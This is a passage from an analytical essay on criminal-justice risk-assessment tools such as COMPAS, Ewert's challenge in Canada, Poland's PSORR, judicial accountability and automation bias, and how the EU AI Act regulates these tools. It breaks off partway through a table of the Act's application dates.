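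Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not meant for decisions about imprisonment. He added that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of the score at sentencing had violated his constitutional right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but couldn't test the score's accuracy without knowing the weights. He also said its use denied him his right to an individual sentence, because COMPAS describes groups, and he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

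In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. On secrecy, the court distinguished his case from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw. Loomis had the same report as his judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of the answers. The court also held that a judge may consider group data alongside other factors when sentencing an individual.

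The dispute over sex shows how little the lawyers and justices knew about COMPAS. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared each person with others of the same sex. The justices approved the use of sex because it makes predictions more accurate, without finding out which side was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and her colleagues had turned it down without giving a reason, although she thought the court "needed all the help it could get".

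The ruling does restrict how Wisconsin judges use COMPAS. They may use it to help divert low-risk people from prison, to set the terms of supervision, and as one factor in judging whether someone would be safe in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

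- The company has refused to disclose how it weights the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
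- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

On 26 June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined Loomis's request to hear the case. Declining a case is not a ruling on the merits, so the Court left open whether the federal constitution allows secret scores at sentencing.

### Can a warning make reliance justified?

A judge's trust in COMPAS is justified if she would rely on it differently were it a bad tool. The five warnings do little to make her reliance depend on the tool's quality, because they would be true whether COMPAS predicted well in Wisconsin or no better than chance. She could respond by giving every score less weight, but she would then lose useful information if the tool is good and still give the scores too much weight if it is worthless.

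The warning about minority offenders is especially hard to act on. A judge with a Black defendant who scored 8 out of 10 might wonder whether to treat the score as a 7 or a 5. Northpointe's figures from Broward County suggest that she shouldn't change it, and she can't tell from ProPublica's figures whether this defendant is one of the people COMPAS wrongly rated as higher risk.

The ruling's plan for updating the warnings is more promising. The justices wanted them revised as research came in, and said that the result of a Wisconsin study could replace the sentence saying that there was none. The report might then state, for example, that 45 of every 100 Wisconsin offenders with this score reoffended within two years, and give the date of the study. That statement would change if the tool got worse, so a judge who read it could be justified in trusting the score.

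The requirement of independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight" and would have decided the same way without it. If a score is acceptable because it changed nothing, there is little point in showing it to the judge. A judge who wants a sentence to survive appeal also has a motive to say the score made no difference. But in Paul Zilly's case, also in Wisconsin, the judge admitted that the score had made a difference.

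The judge's reasons in Loomis's case also weren't fully independent of the score. He cited Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision, and said that the high score reinforced his view. But the answers printed in the COMPAS report included the number of earlier arrests, new charges on probation and returns to custody while on parole. The score therefore partly counted facts the judge had already used again, and without the weights he couldn't tell how much of it was new information.

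Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, by which she meant depending on it for the sentence. The distinction may discourage judges from deferring to a score completely, but considering a score can still add months to a prisoner's sentence.

### Ewert and the missing research

In Wisconsin, the lack of a local study led to a line in a warning, but the Canadian government lost a case over a similar gap. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service had assessed him with a checklist for psychopathy and four tools for predicting violent or sexual reoffending. He objected that the developers had built and tested them mostly on people who weren't Indigenous, and that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous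 prisoners. He wasn't complaining about secrecy, and the scoring rules of some of the tools, such as Static-99, are public.

Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research that settled the matter, and said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint on the grounds that it was reviewing its tools. The courts dismissed his first legal challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was under way. When a later case came to trial, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review. Meanwhile, officials had used results from some of the tools in decisions about his security level, parole and escorted leave.

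An appeal court ruled against him because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. His own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought some cultural bias was likely, but said it might be small enough to tolerate or so large that nobody should use the scores.

Seven of the nine judges took a different view in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. Ewert therefore had to prove only that the service had done too little to check its tools, not that the tools were wrong. The service had known since 2000 of the concern that they might work differently for Indigenous prisoners. It could have studied this, but it had done no such research on these tools. To keep using them, it would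 at least have to do that research, and then drop or adjust the tools if necessary.

The government argued that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. The majority replied that the service must then take steps to use scores that predict well. The two dissenting judges read the statute as a duty to keep correct records, which meant the service had to record Ewert's test results correctly but didn't have to study the tests.

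The majority's approach suits these tools better than a warning does. A prison service can follow thousands of released people to find out whether a score means the same thing for a prisoner's group, but the prisoner can't. A rule like the appeal court's also makes an agency that never studies its tools safer from legal challenge than one that studies them and finds a problem.

But Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law, which overturned none of its decisions about him. His constitutional claims failed because he couldn't show that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or had no rational connection to predicting it. The lack of research that supported his claim under the statute also left him without the evidence he needed for the constitutional ones.

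It took eighteen years to get that far. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, argue that outsiders get a glimpse of such decisions only through cases like this one. (They represented Aboriginal Legal Services, which took part in the appeal.)

### The argument against secret formulas

Ewert shows that publishing a formula does not replace testing it, but critics of secrecy argue that even a tested formula should be public. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, made this case in a 2017 newspaper article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. She wrote that companies often refuse to disclose how their tools work even under a protective order, a court order that lets the defence see a document but forbids it to share the contents. A company concerned only about its competitors should be able to accept such an order.

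The most detailed criticism of COMPAS comes from Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They found signs that even the company's own description of the formula was wrong. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five items, including age, so each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount. They tested this on records from Broward County. At any age, the lowest scores should belong to people with nothing else that raises their score, usually those whose first arrest is the current one. If the guide were right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they did not.

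Rudin and colleagues estimate that an extra year of age lowers the raw violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, but by only 0.025 after 48, roughly an eighth as much. ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score when it calculated that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records, so Rudin and colleagues consider that calculation invalid. The difference in false positive rates doesn't depend on that calculation. Rudin and colleagues can't confirm their reconstruction of the score, because only Northpointe and its clients could check it.

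*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's reply. The company said the guide's description was informal and never meant for technical readers. It also said every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring. Rudin and colleagues point out that "the agency" doesn't include the person being scored. If Wisconsin's corrections department had such access in 2016, it did not help the justices, who got few answers from the state's lawyer.

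The usual defence of trade secrecy is that companies won't invest in research if competitors can copy the results. Rudin and colleagues accept that this is reasonable in general, and that COMPAS took years of work. But they argue that courts don't need COMPAS, because simple open models predict about as well. One of their examples predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. They don't recommend this rule, but a judge could memorise it and immediately see what was wrong with it. Dressel and Farid's two-factor formula also did as well as COMPAS, which supports the claim that simple models can be as accurate.

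A better defence of COMPAS is that it also assesses people's needs. A rule based on age and past offences can't show that someone needs drug treatment, but a long questionnaire might. That is a good reason to buy the questionnaire, but Northpointe could still sell it if the formula for the risk score were public, and counties would still pay for software, training and testing. According to Rudin and colleagues, by 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would let others read it but not freely copy it.

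### The argument for trusting a tested black box

Those on the other side, like Durán and Formanek, hold that tested reliability can justify trust in a process nobody fully understands. Judges have much better grounds for trusting a secret tool that independent analysts test every year than an open formula that nobody has tested. A judge who reads that a pending charge adds three points still doesn't know whether three is the right number. Analysts can also test a tool without its formula, as ProPublica did when it compared COMPAS scores with later arrests.

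Defenders of the scores can also point out that judges are black boxes. The criminologist Shawn Bushway raised this in his response to Rudin and colleagues, who agree that judges without data make more biased and less consistent decisions. A defendant can't see how a judge weighs each factor, and the judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones.

The critics' best reply is that even a judge who trusts a score needs to know what went into it to weigh it alongside other evidence. In another response to Rudin and colleagues, the law professor Brandon Garrett found it ironic that the Loomis justices allowed the score because judges are free to discount it, when a judge understands a secret score no better than the defence does. Suppose a lawyer tells the judge that the defendant has just found a job. If his unemployment raised the score, the judge has reason to lower her estimate of his risk.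 If the score doesn't take employment into account, the same news calls for a smaller adjustment. When the formula is secret, she has to guess which adjustment to make.

A defendant can't learn from an annual study whether his own score is right, so he has a further reason to want the formula. Testing therefore seems to be enough to justify a judge's trust in an instrument, as defenders of black boxes argue, but a defendant also seems to need the formula to challenge his score, as critics argue. If open models predict as well as black boxes, courts gain very little by withholding the formula from him.

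### Which errors would each kind of access reveal?

Different harms of secrecy call for different remedies. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists three problems that the COMPAS dispute exposed: possible violations of due process, the difficulty of ensuring that scores are based on correct inputs, and the lack of independent guarantees of fairness or performance. A person could ask to see the formula, the answers that staff recorded about him, or the results of validation studies, each of which would reveal different errors.

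| Error | Own recorded answers | Formula | Validation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded a fact wrongly | Yes | No | No |
| The wrong fact changed the score | Only with the formula | Only with the answers | No |
| The software miscalculates the score | Only with the formula | Only with the answers | Perhaps, if the study tests the scores the software produced |
| The formula uses a factor that the law forbids | In part, if the report lists every question | Yes | No |
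| The tool predicts badly in this place or for this group | No | No | Yes |
| This person will behave differently from most people with his score | No | No | No |

Being able to see the recorded answers may not be enough to challenge a score, as the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, shows. According to Wexler, the parole board turned him down in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rodríguez reviewed his assessment and concluded that a staff member had answered one question wrongly. The justices in Loomis's case had thought it important that defendants could check such answers. But the board could reply that one answer out of dozens might not matter, and without knowing how the answers were weighted, Rodríguez had no official way to show that it did.

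Rodríguez tried to work out for himself how the disputed answer affected his score. After many years in prison he knew men with similar backgrounds, and some let him see their COMPAS results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another prisoner's answer to that question changed from "yes" to "no" on reassessment, with all his other answers the same, and his score dropped, according to Wexler's account as quoted by The Society Pages. These comparisons gave Rodríguez good reason to think that the disputed answer had raised his own score. He still had the same score when he went back to the board in 2017, but the board released him that year.

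These details come from Rodríguez and Wexler, without the board's account. But if the formula had been public, like the PSA's, Rodríguez could have corrected the total himself without other prisoners' help.

An open formula doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct an error in time. Rudin and colleagues mention a case in which an error in a transparent scoring system contributed to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. They also found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores. Those scores might have been correct, or they might have resulted from errors in the data or the calculation. The researchers couldn't tell which without the formula and the full answers to the COMPAS questionnaire.

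Access to the formula also lets people who aren't defendants object to choices that look technical. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argues that developers of these tools make value judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without legal guidance. Twelve of the questions behind both of COMPAS's reoffending scores are about work and education. A legislature might decide that nobody should spend longer in prison for having left school early, but it can't easily debate this without knowing how much those answers count.

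### Poland's unanswered request

Secrecy about how a score is made doesn't always come from a company. Polish prisons have used a tool called PSORR, the In-depth System for Assessing the Risk of Recidivism, for more than a year. Before that, the staff member responsible for a prisoner's rehabilitation wrote a forecast, which depended on that person's experience and available time. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that PSORR now covers everyone with a sentence of at least three months. A psychologist, a security officer and the staff member responsible for rehabilitation answer its questions separately. PSORR then gives a risk between 20% and 100%, which can influence a prisoner's security classification, permission to leave the prison for work or a visit, electronic monitoring and early release.

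In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice minister for PSORR's source code, a full list of its factors and their weights, and its false positive and false negative rates. It also asked which experts the developers had consulted, since the training materials name only their universities. The ministry didn't supply the information. In late July 2026 the foundation complained to an administrative court about the ministry's failure to act. The court had not set a hearing date when the newspaper reported on the case. The ministry didn't give the newspaper a reason either, so it isn't clear whether it would claim a trade secret.

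Polish judges see some of the inputs. Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the prison division of a court in Opole, says the written part of the report is often more useful than the percentage because it shows what staff entered. The score doesn't bind him. He thinks the importance of each factor should depend on the crime. In his view, having a job matters much more for a man who failed to pay child support than for one who insulted an officer. Sometimes PSORR's forecast is negative but the prison governor recommends release, and Huminiak then has to check which data produced the forecast. He can look for a wrong answer in the data but can't calculate how much it changed the result.

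Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that a prisoner can never score below 20% however hard he tries, although she is sure some of her clients will not reoffend. Paweł Kobes, an academic at the University of Warsaw, replies that the risk is never zero, because every prisoner did something to end up in prison and may pick up bad habits there. He is probably right, but the risk could still be far below 20%. Neither the inputs nor the formula could settle this argument, but the ministry could answer Gorząch by publishing how many of the Polish prisoners who scored 20% went on to reoffend. Even the error rates that the foundation requested might not include that figure.

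## Who answers for a decision that rests on a score?

If the Polish court makes the justice ministry publish PSORR's weights, prisoners will understand their scores better, but no official will yet have had to defend one. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, which can question him and judge what he did. He may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone, but without the possibility of consequences, the actor would only be passing on information.

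Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum: political (parliaments, voters and the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors and inspectorates), professional (disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups and the public). Social forums are often the weakest, because they can ask questions but have little power to impose consequences. The Helsinki Foundation, for example, had to go to court when the ministry didn't answer.

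People, usually several of them, have to answer for a score, because a formula can't justify anything or suffer consequences.

### One score and five answers

Suppose the 22-year-old's score wrongly counts a pending charge that belongs to another man with the same name. The judge sets bail that the 22-year-old can't pay, and he loses his job after a week in jail. To find out why this happened, he needs answers from at least five people or organisations.

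| | Can explain | Can't explain | Who can demand an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Why a pending charge adds three points | Whether this man had one | Researchers and the counties that use the tool; rarely a court |
| **County officials** | Why they chose the tool, and whether anyone has tested it locally | The facts in his file | The county board, auditors and voters |
| **Officer who filled in the score** | Which record showed the charge | Why the charge counts for so much | Her supervisor |
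| **Prosecutor** | Why she cited the score and asked for bail | How reliable the score is | The judge and the head of her office |
| **Judge** | How much the score mattered to her, and what else did | Whether the record and the formula are right | A higher court, a disciplinary body and, in many states, voters |

All five may give honest and reasonable answers. The officer copied what the database showed, and the judge relied on the officer. A clerk in another courthouse may have made the original mistake, but nobody thinks to ask the clerk. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A higher court could lower the man's bail, but it probably wouldn't find out why the database had confused two people.

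Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, who then questions the staff. It can hold every member responsible for everything, which is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on what they did, which Bovens considers the most morally defensible option.

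Who should answer depends on the error. If the file showed that the charge belonged to someone else and the judge ignored this, she should answer for it. If nobody has tested the formula in the county, no single officer is at fault, and the county should answer as an organisation. Nobody at the Dutch probation service was in charge of OxRec, so the Inspectorate examined the whole service and the state secretary answered questions in Parliament.

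### Why the answers run out

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. They are the problem of many hands and people's habits of treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

Bugs are a tempting excuse with risk scores because some errors are inevitable. Most people with the highest arrest score in New Mexico had no new arrest or charge, and nobody owes an apology for each of those scores. But OxRec's swapped formulas were an avoidable error. A forum can often tell the two kinds of error apart if it has test results, whereas a county that never tests its tool can describe any failure as bad luck. If a tool predicts that 34% of a group will have a new arrest and 34% do, the individual misses are ordinary. If only 20% do, someone should explain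 why the county was still using the 34% figure.

A company can own a tool without being liable for it, and can enforce its rights in the tool against the people it affects. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by a lawyer at New York City's Legal Aid Society, describes defendants who regularly couldn't get information for cross-examination because it was a trade secret.

Those people may also have nobody they can successfully sue. In 2017, a man allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers days after being released by a New Jersey court. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the PSA under the state's product liability law. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the PSA was not a "product" under that law. American judges and prosecutors are also generally immune from claims for damages over what they do in court.

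There is a case for some of this protection. If a foundation had to pay for every crime by a released person, it would have a strong reason to make its tool recommend detention. Liability for failing to test a tool, or for misreporting its error rates, wouldn't create that incentive. People can also be morally responsible for harm without being legally liable for it, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says people often miss.

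### Is anyone responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody is responsible for the harm some machines cause. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that a machine that keeps learning after its release will do things neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. It would be unfair to blame any of them if it then caused harm. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

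The argument barely applies to the tools used in criminal justice. The PSA adds up points the same way every time, and OxRec went wrong because its software used the wrong formula, not because it had learned anything. Even if a tool did keep learning, officials could measure how often it was wrong and stop using it. They are responsible for whether they keep using it, even if they can't foresee any particular score.

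Others would say that no responsibility gap can arise in a courtroom, because the judge still decides. She can ignore the score, she signs the order, and a higher court can review it. She can also consider things that the tool can't. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that a computer can't take in a kind of information it has no input for. If the defence lawyer proves that the pending charge belongs to another man, the judge has no excuse for following the score.

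This reply is right about who has to explain the decision, but she isn't necessarily to blame for everything that went wrong. Suppose she relied on a recent local study that an analyst had falsified. She should still explain what she relied on, partly because a higher court might discover the fraud that way, but the fault is the analyst's.

The reply also works only if the person deciding has a real choice. Louisiana's parole board must turn away most prisoners whom TIGER rates a moderate risk, so its members have little to explain. The state's legislators made that decision in advance for thousands of people. They answer for it mainly to voters, and the prisoners can't vote.

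#### The wrong person, or a person who hides

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that the nearest human operator would be blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include airline pilots and the staff of a nuclear power station.

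Probation and police officers are more likely than judges to be in this position. Dutch officers signed reports containing faulty OxRec scores, so a reader might blame them for a fault they couldn't have seen. Spanish police are allowed to raise VioGén's rating, so after a killing people will ask why the officer didn't. The question is fair if the woman told the officer something alarming that the questionnaire didn't cover. If the officer had no such sign, the people who built and maintain the system should answer instead.

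In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham say that a person launders his agency if he obscures his responsibility by having a technology or process act for him and letting it stop others from demanding an account of the results. Risk assessment in sentencing is one of the cases they discuss.

Choosing a cutoff is a value judgment, but officials can easily avoid responsibility for it by presenting it as a finding of the tool. Kentucky's legislature did rather well in this respect with its 2011 law, which favoured release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of defendants had one of those ratings, but judges had been waiving money bail for only 32%. Anyone could therefore see that the legislature wanted more leniency, and could vote against its members for it. But the law also let judges blame the legislature for their release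 decisions.

### Did the recommendation give judges cover?

Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In spring 2011 its tool gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, with up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A court employee phoned the judge within a day of the booking and could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within minutes. After a law took effect on 8 June, the employee had to mention the level, which came with a recommendation. The judge could still reject the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

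Because the scoring itself didn't change, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. If recommendations influence judges only by telling them about risk, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, because they could already learn the risk level. If recommendations also make a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge, judges should have become more lenient, but only with people rated low or moderate risk.

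Relative to high-risk defendants, the share of people in those two groups who avoided money bail did rise, by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%.

Albright then compared people on either side of the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the person with 13 gets the recommendation. Before the law, people just below the cutoff were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, which is large given that only about 16% of people with 14 points avoided money bail.

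The new duty to discuss risk levels complicates this, since some judges may have ignored them before. Albright checked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which means the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely for people near the cutoff.

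Another check used people accused of misdemeanours who had no points on the risk score. A judge can easily see that they are low-risk without a formula, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study gives strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but much weaker evidence about why. Albright infers from a model of judges' incentives that the recommendation protected them from blame, but nobody measured blame directly. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted, or because it saved them from giving a reason. Another version of Albright's abstract refers only to "the cost of certain decisions", which could include the small effort of giving a reason.

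If the recommendation did protect judges from blame, they may not have used that protection equally for all defendants. According to slides on an earlier version of Albright's study, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

Departing from an assessment, even unknowingly, can also increase the blame for a mistake. In November 2021 Darrell Brooks drove into a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and killed six people. He was free on $1,000 bail, the amount that the Milwaukee district attorney's office had requested. The district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly, as Albright notes, because the bail was inconsistent with Brooks's risk assessment. The district attorney said that the overworked junior prosecutor who requested the bail had never seen the assessment, because it wasn't in the office's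 computer system.

### What judges say about the scores

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Judges opened most of those hearings by saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges who wanted to go against a score habitually said they were ruling "despite" the score and added a brief remark about the case.

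One of them, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, detained a man with a low score because he had carried an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition. She also dismissed high scores, including that of a 62-year-old with a long record who had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Either decision may have been right. But a judge who says the assessment guides her, yet follows it only when she already agrees with it, hasn't explained the basis for her decisions.

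Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, and that this helps them justify punitive decisions. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. Judge Hall, who gave the clearest admission of shifting responsibility, used scores to justify leniency. When a victim wanted someone locked up, Hall sometimes said that the law and the score guided the court towards release. This fits the results from Kentucky, where the recommendation was also lenient. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews record what judges said about scores and can't show how the scores affected outcomes.

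Hall's remark also shows how hard it is to recognise agency laundering. If the score was a real reason for his decision and he had grounds to trust it, he was giving the victim an honest explanation, but he would have said the same words if he had already decided and was using the score to end the argument and avoid responsibility. Transcripts of many hearings would reveal more by showing whether a judge mentions scores as readily when they count against her decision as when they support it.

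Judges told Esthappan that they feared public anger over people they released. Judges in one county had a name for the fear of appearing in the next day's local newspaper. They faced no similar scrutiny for jailing someone who would have behaved well if released, so a judge who detains too many people may never have to explain her decisions to anyone but a higher court.

### Does the public accept the excuse?

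There is little direct evidence on whether people blame a judge less for following a score. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions in 2021, with 200 people in each. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person doing the same task, and they expected both to justify their decisions. People seem willing to blame a program, but this doesn't show that they would blame the judge less.

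In an experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI system and whose patient had come to harm. When the system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect doctors. If people view judges the same way, a score would protect a judge best when it supports the decision most of her colleagues would have made anyway. But the participants were assessing legal liability for medical harm, and voters may be less forgiving about a violent crime.

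### What can an official say besides the number?

A judge whose trust in a score is justified can better explain her decision. Suppose a higher court asks why she ordered weekly reporting for a man with a score of 5. If her county tests its tool, she can say that about 34% of people with this score had a new arrest or charge in the latest local study, and that she asked the man's lawyer whether the pending charge was really his. The court can check both statements. If the county has never tested its tool, she can say only that the score was 5. The court then knows what influenced her but has no reason to think she was right to rely on it.

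If each judge releases a man who then commits a robbery, the press will cover both cases the same way. The first judge learns that her care made no difference to the coverage, and next time she may look for ways to avoid blame instead of looking for evidence.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to answer to others makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed and care more about how people reach a decision than about its result. A judge facing an election is in nearly the opposite situation, because voters know little about the case and clearly want released people to commit no crimes. This may partly explain why, in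 the study by Angelova and colleagues, following detention recommendations more closely before elections did little to reduce misconduct.

What people have to answer for also matters. In a flight-simulation experiment in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, didn't have this benefit. Several of the judges Esthappan interviewed were under pressure to get through long lists of cases, and one found the score most useful when he had no time to read the file.

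A county could come closer to meeting Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by having a panel review a random sample of bail decisions, including detentions, without knowing how they turned out. The panel would ask each judge what she relied on and why. A judge who could cite only the score would have a reason to find out how well it worked.

### Trust in the courts

Most people who hear about a bail decision will never see such a review, so they have to decide whether to trust the court. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, distinguishes public trust, people's willingness to accept a court's authority when they are uncertain, from trustworthiness, whether the court deserves that trust. People may accept even an unpopular ruling if they think the process was fair. Flórez Rojas argues that this confidence erodes when courts use opaque tools, delegate decisions without control or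 adopt the biases in old data. The argument is plausible, but it is based on legal analysis and case studies in five countries, and Flórez Rojas did not measure public confidence before and after a court adopted a tool.

Experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) provide some support. Participants considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. It seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine can't understand a person's point of view. A human judge who consults a score is a much milder case, so any loss of trust would probably be smaller.

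A court can also gain trust that it hasn't earned. A judge may well reassure people by announcing that a statistically validated tool guides her decisions, but few can ask when and where it was validated. The Dutch probation service could have made the same announcement about OxRec while its software was faulty.

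## Do laws that require a human decision keep reliance in check?

Lawmakers worried about blind trust in scores have mostly required a person to make the final decision. A judge who accepts every score still meets that requirement, so its value depends on what else the law demands of the judge and the tool. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses, lists others as high-risk and requires human oversight.

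### What the AI Act bans and what it allows

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 5*, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this doesn't outlaw crime prediction in general. For example, under *Recital 42*, customs software that uses known trafficking routes to predict where drugs will be remains legal because it doesn't profile anyone.

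There is also an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts linked to the crime. This exception is better suited to detectives investigating a suspect than to probation officers, who have to predict future crimes.

In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate says that OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, appears at first sight to fit the definition of a banned system, but is lawful because the probation officer's final assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), agree that it would be illegal without human involvement. The officer is therefore both a check on the tool and a legal condition for using it.

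Systems that the ban doesn't cover may still be "high-risk". Annex III, point 6(d), lists those that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it covers prisons and probation services. The European Commission's advice service also treats tools that assess the danger to a possible victim of domestic violence as high-risk. That would include Spain's VioGén, if VioGén is an AI system.

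A supplier can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system doesn't materially influence decisions. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a prison service can't avoid the duties by claiming that its staff give the scores little weight.

The duties include risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias and override the output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

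Awareness wouldn't have helped much with OxRec's worst fault, the swapped formulas, because no officer could have spotted it from a single case. But Article 14 might have improved the training. In the staff podcast, the advice for an officer who thought a risk was medium when OxRec rated it low was to check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium, and to adjust their professional judgement accordingly.

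The accuracy and documentation duties were more likely to expose the swap, because somebody would have had to test the software. But suppliers of tools that predict reoffending will assess their own compliance. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside assessor.

### Waiting until 2030

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

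| Date | What applies to criminal justice tools |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new systems, and for older ones whose design changes significantly after that date |
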